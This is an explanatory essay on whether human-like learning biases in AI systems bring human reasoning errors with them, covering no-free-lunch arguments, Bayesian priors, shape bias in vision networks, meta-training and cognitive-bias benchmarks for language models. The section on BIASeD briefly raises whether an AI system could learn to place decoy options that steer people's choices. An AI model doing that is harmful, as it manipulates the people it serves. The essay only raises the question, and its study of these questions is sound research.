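# Do human-like learning biases give AI systems human reasoning errors?

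## What inductive bias is, and how a useful one produces errors

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. The term comes from machine learning but also applies to people, who can learn a word or recognise a kind of animal from a few examples. People also make predictable mistakes. They settle on a belief too early, fill in facts and reasons they don't have, and fear harmless things. Some of these mistakes may come from the same preferences that make human learning fast. If so, engineers who give machines similar preferences to help them learn quickly might also cause them to make similar mistakes.

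No learner can do without preferences, so removing them can't resolve the worry. Suppose an unknown rule assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts about 288 quintillion rules that fit the three observations, and these rules split evenly over the nineteen possible answers. A learner that treats them all as equally likely therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw anything. In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules remain, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular answer for an unseen input. If the rules are equally likely, each answer therefore has a probability of 1/k. This is one of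 the "no free lunch" theorems. On average over all possible rules, no method of prediction beats guessing, so a method that does well on some rules has to do badly on others.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience can't supply the missing preference, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem and the same count applies to it. They imagine a population of creatures, each hard-wired with one rule, in which a creature dies when its rule gives the wrong output. After three days, the survivors all handle 4, 8 and 11 correctly. But if the starting population covered every rule evenly, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Some preference has to be there at the start, and simplicity is the obvious candidate. The rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits the three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. It looks contrived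 to us, but how simple a rule looks depends on the language it is written in.

The no free lunch theorems average over every possible rule, and nearly all of those rules are patternless noise that nobody has to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that real datasets compress well, which means they have structure, and that neural networks favour structured sequences even with random weights, before any training. So one broad preference for simple patterns can serve a learner well across many real tasks, but only because the world happens to suit it. Whether a given preference causes noticeable errors therefore depends on the environments the learner meets.

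### An example with apples and pears

A teacher puts three red apples in box A and three green pears in box B without explaining why. The rule could be that box A is for round things, or that it is for red things. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the shape rule is four times as likely as the colour rule, which gives the shape rule a probability of 80%. This is its *prior*, the probability a learner gives an explanation before seeing the evidence at hand. The six fruits don't change the 80%, because both rules predict them equally well.

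Then the teacher puts a green apple in box B. Suppose the teacher slips one time in ten. If shape is the rule, the apple landed in B by mistake, which had a 10% chance of happening. If colour is the rule, the chance was 90%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of those two chances:

4/1 × 0.10/0.90 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. After one fruit, the learner has gone from being fairly confident in shape to doubting it.

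How much the prior helps depends on which rule the teacher is using. The table shows the learner's belief in the *true* rule as it sees more fruits on which the two rules disagree, assuming the teacher happens to make no mistakes.

| Separating fruits seen | Shape is true, prior 4 to 1 for shape | Colour is true, prior 4 to 1 for shape | Either is true, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
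| 1 | 97% | 69% | 90% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 95% | 99% |

A learner that prefers shape and wants to be 97% sure before it acts needs one such fruit if the rule is shape and three if it is colour. Without a preference, it would need two either way. If four out of five boxes in its world go by shape, its prior is exactly right, and its first guess about a green apple is correct 80% of the time, against 50% for a learner with no preference. If four out of five go by colour instead, its first guess is correct only 20% of the time.

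The learner in the colour world hasn't reasoned badly. It applied Bayes' rule without a slip, and it was wrong because its prior suited somewhere else. This matters for the vocabulary. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard such as logic or probability theory. Measured against probability theory, this learner has no cognitive bias at all; measured against getting the fruit into the right box, it errs again and again. Any claim that a person or a machine is "biased" needs its standard stated. (Young children do lean towards shape when they learn names for objects, and so do some trained image networks.)

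In everyday speech, and in much writing on AI, "bias" means prejudice. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), for example, cites tests in which language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of Standard American English who had said the same thing. Inductive bias doesn't imply prejudice, and a prior for shape isn't unfair to anyone. The two meanings can overlap, since a learner may well use dialect as a cue to character, but most of the errors discussed here have nothing to do with social groups.

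### Are human errors faults or good bets?

Psychologists disagree about what human reasoning errors mean, and each side gives a different reason to expect the same errors in machines.

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974) describes *heuristics*, quick rules of judgement that ignore part of the available information. For example, people judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object. This usually works, but it makes them overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. Judgements of probability go wrong in the same way. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the two conditions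 should differ by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², about 5.4, but people gave essentially the same answers in both. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but said 50% when they had a sketch with no relevant information. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype, which doesn't depend on the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

These people had a good prior and dropped it, which is nearly the opposite of the apple learner's mistake of holding on to a prior that didn't suit its world. So human-like errors needn't all come from strong priors, and a theory that explains one of them may not explain another.

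Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object to treating heuristics as second-best. Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger goes through the clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that separates the cities. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. It used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

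The explanation comes from statistics, where "bias" has yet another technical meaning:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

When a method is trained on many different samples from the same source, its bias is how far its average answer lies from the truth, and its variance is how much its answers differ from one sample to the next. A flexible method can have no bias and still predict badly, because it fits the random variation in each sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to 30 daily London temperatures at a time. More flexible curves matched those 30 days better, but a fairly simple one predicted the other days best. Ignoring information often helps when data are scarce, but not always. They also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best does worse than a version of itself that takes into account how the clues depend on one another.

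Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that the best heuristic for a person is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the time and mental effort it takes. On this view, a fair number of classic errors look like a sensible use of a limited brain. They grant that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". When a model built this way fails to match what people do, the researcher may also revise the assumed limits and try again. This flexibility makes the method good for producing explanations but weaker for showing that people are close to optimal.

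As *CogBias* (2026) observes, both camps accept that heuristics produce systematic departures from the textbook answer in the laboratory. They disagree mostly about what to call these errors and why they occur.

None of the three accounts was a theory of language models, so applying them to machines takes some interpretation. If an error comes from a particular rule of thumb, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, then a machine that judges by resemblance should neglect proportions however fast it runs, unlike one that works from the proportions.

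Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that using less information can work better than using more, even when information and computation are unlimited. The benefit depends on how much data the learner has and where the data come from. A very powerful machine with only a handful of examples should therefore still gain by ignoring some of what it sees, and it should then fail where people do. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) extends this argument. It uses language models to generate learning tasks with the statistics of everyday life, and derives from those tasks a model of how people learn and decide. If human preferences do come from such statistics, a machine that learned from the same statistics should have the same preferences.

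The resource account implies the largest differences between people and machines. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. Machines needn't share these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more text than a person could speak aloud in 5,000 years. A computer with an enormous stored table can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, while the fastest people take around 50, using routines that fit in a booklet. Griffiths expects a machine without one of these limits to lack the matching human trait. A machine that does face the limit, for instance when it has to learn a new user's habits quickly, may become more like us.

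### How a language model learns

Language models are an awkward test of these predictions because they lack many human limits but learn from text written by people who have them.

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by adjustable weights, that learns to predict text. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. In *finetuning*, which follows, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as instructions with good responses, and on rewards, some of which come from people's preferences between answers. Many models also learn to write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before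 they answer.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human learner encounters roughly 10 million to 100 million words, far fewer than the models need, and they take this gap as evidence that the models lack human-like inductive biases. But they add that a pretrained network can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and may generalise quite differently from the same network with untrained weights. A model's inductive bias could therefore mean either the preferences built into the network and its training algorithm or the preferences it brings to a new problem after pretraining. The latter could easily be more human-like.

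### Three explanations for a human-like error

When a model makes a mistake that looks human, there are three explanations to consider, and they can hold in combination.

An error has a **shared cause** when the same learning or decision mechanism produces it in people and in the machine. For example, if a child and a program have the same strong prior for shape, that prior will make both missort green apples. Evidence for a shared cause would be an error that rises and falls in both when researchers change something the mechanism depends on, such as the number of examples or the order of the information. The evidence would be much stronger if the error also appeared in a machine that had never been trained on human text or human ratings.

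Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make a claim of this kind about anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. They argue that anchoring results from taking in information in sequence, which language models do by design and people do because working memory is small. They predicted that a number shown before the background facts would pull people's estimates more than one shown after, and in an experiment with 289 people it did. Their mathematics shows that an earlier number leaves some trace in a model's answer and that order can matter, but this falls well short of showing that people and models err for the same reason. They also report a standardised effect (the difference between the groups divided by the spread within them) of 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages and spreads in the paper imply a value nearer 0.8.

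A **copied error** is one the machine reproduces because human text or human feedback contains it. Such an error should be stronger where the text shows it more often and weaker when developers remove those examples, and it may appear only after finetuning on human preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, that people had preferred 12 units of one invented currency to 11 units of another, where a unit of each had the same value. Because 12 units are worth more than 11, the choice is not evidence that people like the first currency better, but the models favoured it anyway. In another study, the prompt contained scientific papers on loss aversion, the habit of weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the effect a paper reported, the more loss-averse the models' own choices became, although the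 papers described it as a bias. These results are good evidence that models copy what is in the prompt, but weaker evidence about what they copy from pretraining.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that copying can't fully explain models' biases. They point out that models often show a bias more strongly than the people who wrote the training text, and that models form some biases the text could hardly have taught them, such as a preference for writing by other language models. The exaggeration is weak evidence against copying, because training might copy a bias and then strengthen it, but the new biases are harder to explain that way.

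**Resemblance.** An error of this kind looks human but has a different cause. GPT-4 counted letters more accurately when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 is much more common in written text. A person who miscounts has usually lost their place. Ticking off the letters with a pencil would fix that, and there is no reason to think people count better when the answer is a round number. The evidence for resemblance comes from changing a condition that should matter to only one of the learners and finding that only that learner's errors change.

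Some cases fall into more than one of these categories. A model might learn from human writing a prior that is accurate in ordinary cases, then make an error in an unusual case where the prior fails. The text contained no error to copy, but the model wouldn't have had the prior without it. If people hold the same prior and combine it with evidence in the same way, that counts as a shared cause, even though the model learned the prior by reading.

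## Building human-like learning biases into machines

Researchers have changed a network's preferences by selecting the examples it learns from, giving it extra things to predict, choosing the weights it starts with, or correcting it directly towards human judgements. They usually check whether the network got better at its task or more like people, but rarely whether it also picked up people's mistakes.

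### Shape, texture and colour

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard training set for convolutional networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. Many researchers assumed that these networks recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures with an algorithm that repaints one image in the style of another. People and networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for a standard network called ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for three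 other networks.

The training photographs were largely responsible. A network that could only see patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn shape. To encourage shape learning, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted cat keeps its outline, but its fur turns into brushstrokes that don't identify it as a cat. The small-patch network scored only 10% on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81% of the time in the cat-and-elephant test, up from 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

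The retrained network was also more accurate on images with noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, but less accurate on blurred ones. Another version, trained on both image sets and then further on ordinary ImageNet alone, was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the original (76.7% against 76.1%). Texture had been a *shortcut*, a surface cue that predicts the right answer in training but fails elsewhere. The more human-like preference worked better for most purposes.

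This doesn't tell us whether the network acquired human errors. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and the instructions to participants made that clear. The distorted photographs do have correct labels, but Geirhos and colleagues compared how often people and networks were right on them, not which pictures they got wrong. If two observers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, a measure of whether two observers agree in this way more often than expected by chance.

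A year before the texture experiment, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* that networks trained on ImageNet do have a shape bias. The two results are compatible because Ritter and colleagues compared shape with colour, not texture. They borrowed the design from studies of how children learn names. The network sees an object, a second object of the same shape but a different colour, and a third of the same colour but a different shape. The researchers then test whether it groups the second or the third with the first. A network called Inception chose the shape match 68% of the time on photographs from a child-development laboratory and 97% on a set the researchers collected from the web.

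The researchers then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies ended up almost equally accurate, but their shape bias on the laboratory photographs varied, with a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. There was essentially no relationship between a copy's accuracy and the strength of its bias. A second network, which learned new categories from Inception's output, inherited the bias of whichever copy it was attached to. An engineer can therefore build a system with a bias they didn't choose and can't detect from the usual scores.

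Ritter and colleagues point out that a shape bias would hurt in classifying fruit, which often differ more in colour than in shape, so they advise caution about building a fruit classifier on these networks. The apple learner has the same problem. Ritter and colleagues didn't build the classifier to test how much the bias would hurt.

Retraining a network on altered pictures can strengthen its shape bias, and so can changing its architecture. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) strengthens the bias by changing the layers that condense neighbouring values into one.

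### Borrowing people's descriptions

Most human preferences are harder to define than a shape bias, so Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tried to build them into machines without defining them first.

The researchers first studied what patterns people expect on a 4 by 4 board of red and white tiles. Each participant guessed the colour of one covered tile, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the board with that guess filled in and a different tile covered. After many rounds, boards made this way drift towards patterns people find natural, such as lines and letter shapes. For comparison, the researchers trained a small network to fill in covered tiles on these boards with over 99% accuracy, then used it to generate boards by the same procedure. The machine-made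 boards had similar statistics, including about the same number of red tiles, but no person had shaped them directly.

In a game played on these boards, a player starts with one red tile showing and tries to uncover the other red tiles while turning over as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human-made boards, but a network that learned the game by trial and error did better on the machine-made ones, even though it had practised only on human-made boards.

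Kumar and colleagues next gave the network a second job during training. While it played, it also had to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board:

total loss = game loss + c × description loss

The training algorithm adjusts the weights to minimize the total, and c sets how much the descriptions count. Some networks got human-written descriptions, which often used ideas like "U shape". Others got automatic descriptions that listed only the position of every red tile. A third group learned from short computer programs that draw the board, with or without a library of reusable routines.

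The human descriptions improved the network's performance on human-made boards (p < 0.0001) and worsened it on machine-made ones (p = 0.021), giving it the same pattern of strengths as people. The lists of positions improved performance on both kinds of board, but the network still did better on the machine-made ones. Programs with a library also produced the human pattern, while with programs that lacked one, the network's performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of board (p = 0.11). The human pattern therefore seems to depend on whether the descriptions compress the board into reusable ideas, not on whether they are in English.

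This is the clearest case here of a benefit and a drawback appearing together. The descriptions contained no examples of people playing the game badly, so the network can't have copied its new weakness from them. More likely, it learned a bias toward lines and letter shapes, which led to mistakes on boards that had none. But the score only counts white tiles, and Kumar and colleagues didn't check whether the network turned over the same wrong tiles as people. A match would have been much stronger evidence for a shared cause. The game also provides little evidence about errors such as believing something too soon or inventing a reason.

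### Starting from a better place

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) took the opposite approach and specified the preference exactly. They studied formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They built a prior over these languages by randomly combining operations from a small basic set, so that rules with few operations are much more likely than complicated ones.

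A network can't read a prior, but it can practise on examples drawn from one. Each round of practice goes like this:

1. Draw a language from the prior, and produce some strings for training and others for testing.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the *original* network's weights so that the next copy would learn this language better.

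This is called meta-training because it improves the network's ability to learn. After 25,000 rounds, the original network has starting weights that let it learn a new language quickly. McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 languages it had never seen. It learned from few examples almost as well as a program that does the Bayesian calculation explicitly, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples to do as well. The meta-trained network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the explicit program took between a minute and seven days.

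They then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With all the data, the two networks performed almost equally, with the meta-trained one scoring 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With a small network and one thirty-second of the data, the gap was much larger, at 51.2 for the meta-trained network and 57.4 for the ordinary one. This is to be expected, since a preference matters most when there is little evidence.

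Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that the network does not have a Bayesian prior. In Bayesian learning, the prior penalizes complicated explanations throughout learning. Meta-training only sets where learning starts, and after that the network just fits the data. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it overfitted on all 56 languages, most visibly where the test contained many new strings.

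They also object to the scoring, which looked only at the 25 most common strings in each language. In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training examples, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 As, and predicted it too early for longer ones. With a hundred times more data, it was correct up to 45 As. The explicit Bayesian program had learned the actual rule, which works for any length.

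These are serious objections to the word "prior". They are weaker objections to the claim that meta-training gives a network an inductive bias, since starting weights that change what a network concludes from ten examples are a bias in the broad sense. That bias doesn't last through long training, so anyone testing whether errors come with it would have to report how much training the network had received when they tested it.

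There was little reason to expect human errors, because the prior was adapted from Yang and Piantadosi's *One model for the learning of language* (2022), which deliberately leaves out the specific biases and limitations that experiments have found in human learners. The closest thing to a human quirk that McCoy and Griffiths measured was priming, the tendency to expect a sentence similar to a recent one. The meta-trained network showed more priming than the ordinary one, as they had predicted from an operation in the prior that repeats part of a string. This isn't obviously a mistake, since 2.8% of the parents' sentences exactly repeated the previous one. People also lose count of long strings, but neither team compared the network's counting failures with people's.

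Griffiths and colleagues cite other meta-trained networks that reproduce people's error patterns. They also observe that imitating people on tasks about combining rules often means following the rules less perfectly. Meta-training can therefore produce human-like errors if the practice tasks reward them.

### Matching people's sense of similarity

Researchers can also train models directly on people's judgements, without a theory of what people prefer. People are usually asked to pick the odd one out of three pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on features like texture and background colour.

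There are millions of human answers to questions like this, but they cover only a few thousand pictures, and a large model trained directly on so few would overfit and lose other skills. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) avoided this by first building a teacher model. They kept an existing vision model's weights fixed and trained a small add-on to match people's choices, including how uncertain people were about each one. The teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time on new questions, close to the maximum of about 66.7% that is possible given how often people disagree with each other. It then answered millions of questions about ImageNet pictures, and the researchers finetuned other models to match its probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

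To test the result, the researchers collected new answers from 473 people. On questions that compare broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, the models agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time before finetuning and 66% to 69% afterward. The finetuned models exceeded the 62% agreement of a single person, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. Gains on fine distinctions within a category were smaller. On the broad questions, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to answer also rose, from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

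The finetuned models also did better on ordinary tasks. Given one labelled example of each category, they classified new pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to misclassify.

Agreement with people is a poor way to look for human errors, because a model gets credit for sharing the majority's mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is "full of flaws" and leave to future work how to learn from people without picking up those flaws. They didn't test for any particular flaw. The engineer-and-lawyer problem would be an obvious test. In it, people judge how likely someone is to be an engineer by how much his description resembles one, and neglect the proportions of engineers and lawyers in the group. A model with a more human sense of resemblance has part of what it would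 need to make that mistake, but it would also have to use resemblance where it should use the proportions, and nothing in the finetuning teaches that.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) tunes a small network on top of a language model so that its prior over explanations fits people's judgements. If some of those judgements are mistaken, the tuning may well build the mistakes into the prior along with the good guesses.

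### Giving a network the wrong prior on purpose

*From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) focuses its experiment on human errors, which it measures using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People had made 13,606 attempts at 75 of these puzzles, and many of them had given the same wrong answers.

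Their network takes a graph as input, a set of points with lines between some of them, rather than the grid itself. The researchers set the prior by deciding what counts as a point and which points to join. In one puzzle, the rule is to turn a coloured region green if it has fewer than three tiles. With one point per region, labelled with its colour and size, and no lines between points, the network learned the rule from four examples. When the researchers removed the sizes, it never learned the rule. It sometimes turned all the blue regions green, or all the blue and grey ones, which were the two most common mistakes people made. The network was given only the puzzle's own examples, so it can't have copied these mistakes from human answers.

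In another puzzle, the right answer is to rotate a pattern, but many people mirror it. A search program adjusted the graph until the network's answer matched a given human answer. It joined every tile to every other tile to get the rotation, and only immediate neighbours to get the mirror image.

This is good evidence that a wrong assumption about what matters in a puzzle is enough to produce a specific human mistake. It is weaker evidence that people make the mistake for that reason. The search program was designed to find graphs that gave the human answer, and with enough freedom it might find one for many answers that nobody gives. In a third puzzle, it found the same graph for the right answer and a common wrong one, and the answer depended on which points the trained network relied on. Do and colleagues looked at only a few puzzles this closely. A better test would be to ask people beforehand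 whether they were paying attention to size or colour, and then predict their answers.

It also differs from the situation engineers would face, because nobody would remove region sizes from a network to help it learn. The worry is about preferences that help in most cases and fail in some, and Kumar's board game is still the better model of those.

### Why anyone wants this

Part of the motive is efficiency, but some AI safety researchers also hope that a model with human-like learning biases may generalise as people do on tasks nobody tested, and so do what people meant more often. Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, argues that people learn trust, honesty and a willingness to accept correction, so understanding how they do it might help future AI systems learn the same. The entry estimates that the equivalent of about four people work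 on this full-time.

The evidence so far supports a modest version of this hope. Muttenthaler's models improved on tasks that were not part of their finetuning, so human-like preferences can carry over from one visual task to another. No experiment here tests whether they also carry over from sorting pictures to being honest. It would not make sense to instil every human bias, since some are harmful or prejudiced. Someone has to choose which ones to instil, and the results above suggest that the same bias may both help and hurt. In the board game, the expectations that helped on one kind of board seem to have hurt performance on the other.

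In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose that AI systems should be designed to "model, understand and possibly replicate" human cognitive biases. They select 20 biases and sort them by the stage of human decision-making they affect, from how information is presented to the final choice. The paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

A program can model a human bias without replicating it. For example, it can warn a gambler that people tend to expect a run of heads to end, without making that error in its own predictions. As an example of replication, Gulati and colleagues cite spam filters with two human habits built in, which are to treat "if A then B" as also implying "if B then A" and "if not A then not B". Both inferences are logical fallacies, but the filters beat the best alternatives when the training data were few and unbalanced. This fits the view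 that some errors are a side effect of learning quickly. Gulati and colleagues don't report how the filters performed on messages where these fallacies should cause errors.

They also hope that knowledge of human biases will move technology "from manipulation to collaboration", but the same knowledge can be used for either. One example they give is the decoy effect, where adding a worse option to a menu changes which of the other options people choose. They ask whether an AI system could learn to recognise decoys and whether it could learn to place them.

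## How researchers test whether a machine shares a human error

Most tests of language models copy the design of a psychology experiment. Researchers write two prompts that differ only in the feature expected to cause a bias, give both to the model, and measure how much its answers differ.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used this design to test 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 pairs of prompts per bias. In their anchoring test, the model plays a manager setting a budget, such as one for promoting a telecommunications company's new service package. In the control prompt, the model has to choose a level from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt puts another question before that choice. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which draws on the same tests, gives the example "Do you intend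 to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" The number in the question varies from pair to pair, and the description of the situation contains no other numbers, so if the model's answers consistently shift towards it, the question must be the cause.

The score compares how far the two answers lie from a reference point, y. If a₁ is the answer to the control prompt and a₂ the answer to the treatment prompt, then, leaving out a sign that corrects for the order of the options:

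score = (|a₁ − y| − |a₂ − y|) / max(|a₁ − y|, |a₂ − y|)

For anchoring, the natural reference point is the anchor. If the anchor is 74%, a model that chooses 40% without it and 60% with it moves from 34 points away to 14, and scores (34 − 14)/34, or 0.59. A score of 0 means the answer got no closer to the anchor, and 1 means it landed exactly on it. The 20 models averaged about 0.4. GPT-4o, one of the most capable models tested, scored 0.60.

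Single scores are noisy, though. Malberg and colleagues also tested a program that picked its answers at random. Its scores averaged about zero, but their average absolute value was 0.54, higher than for any of the language models. Ranking models by average absolute score therefore partly measures how erratic they are. The formula also divides by the distance the model started from, so a move from 80% to 70% gets nearly the same score (0.33) as a move from 20% to 40% (0.37).

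It is also debatable whether the pull is an error. A budget has no correct answer, and a manager whose colleague asks about going above 74% might reasonably take the question as a hint. In their experiments on people, Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by spinning a wheel of fortune to get the number, so it obviously meant nothing. *CogBias* partly addresses the problem by comparing a high anchor with a low one, so that both prompts contain the extra question and only the number differs.

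Scores from different sets of tests are hard to compare. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. That range is hard to judge without knowing how often people would give the same answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, combined reasoning problems with personality questionnaires, including one on how much the respondent enjoys thinking. A model's answers to that questionnaire are self-descriptions, which are weak evidence of how it reasons.

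A bias score shows that a model reacts to a cue. For stronger evidence that it shares the human error, researchers can give the model and people the same new items, which the model can't have memorised. They can then check whether people and models make the same mistakes (error consistency), as well as how many they make. They can also fit one mathematical model of strategy to both groups and check whether the same settings describe them.

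### From GPT-3 to current models

In 2022, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of standard problems from cognitive psychology. It often did as well as people, but small changes in wording could make its answers badly wrong.

The same year, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested language models for content effects, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows partly by how believable it is. For example, the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers. People accept arguments like this more readily than equally invalid ones with implausible conclusions, and so did the models. This result is consistent with a shared cause, because a learner that has seen mostly true statements has some reason to expect true conclusions. It is also consistent with copying,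 because human writing contains many bad arguments for true conclusions.

Hagendorff and colleagues, in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), tested language models on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Up to GPT-3, larger models gave the tempting answers more often. The ChatGPT models got most of the puzzles right, even when the researchers told them to answer as briefly as possible without explaining. A human-like error can therefore appear as models improve and later disappear.

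Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found that models solved famous probability paradoxes almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox. When they disguised the paradoxes without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. They also tested eight models, each with and without chain of thought, on two new sets of problems. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 exercises with a misleading intuitive answer. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on the misleading exercises. Chain of thought generally helped much more on these than on the textbook exercises.

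A disguised version of the Monty Hall problem shows how memory can produce an error. In the original, a contestant hoping to win a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows what is behind each door, opens another door with no car behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the disguised version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep" worth more than the car. The contestant wants the golden sheep, but the host doesn't know it is special. The host opens one of the other doors to show a sheep, choosing at random if both hide one, and the contestant sees the ordinary sheep.

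If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had a 50% chance of revealing the ordinary sheep. The contestant's door can't hide the ordinary sheep, since the host has revealed it elsewhere. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be there, and staying wins two times in three. Several models answered "switch", which is the right answer in the original game. Their mistake differs from the usual human mistake in the original game, which is to think that switching makes no difference.

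Twenty problems is a small set, and some of the stronger models recognised the original paradox in its disguised form. The drop is still good evidence that models pass famous tests partly because those tests appeared in their training data.

Some biases seem to have grown as models improved. Malberg and colleagues found no clear overall relation between capability and bias, but their scores for individual biases moved in different directions:

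| Bias | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivorship bias (judging from successes and ignoring failures) | −0.01 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Loss aversion | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Anchoring | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Bandwagon effect (following the majority) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

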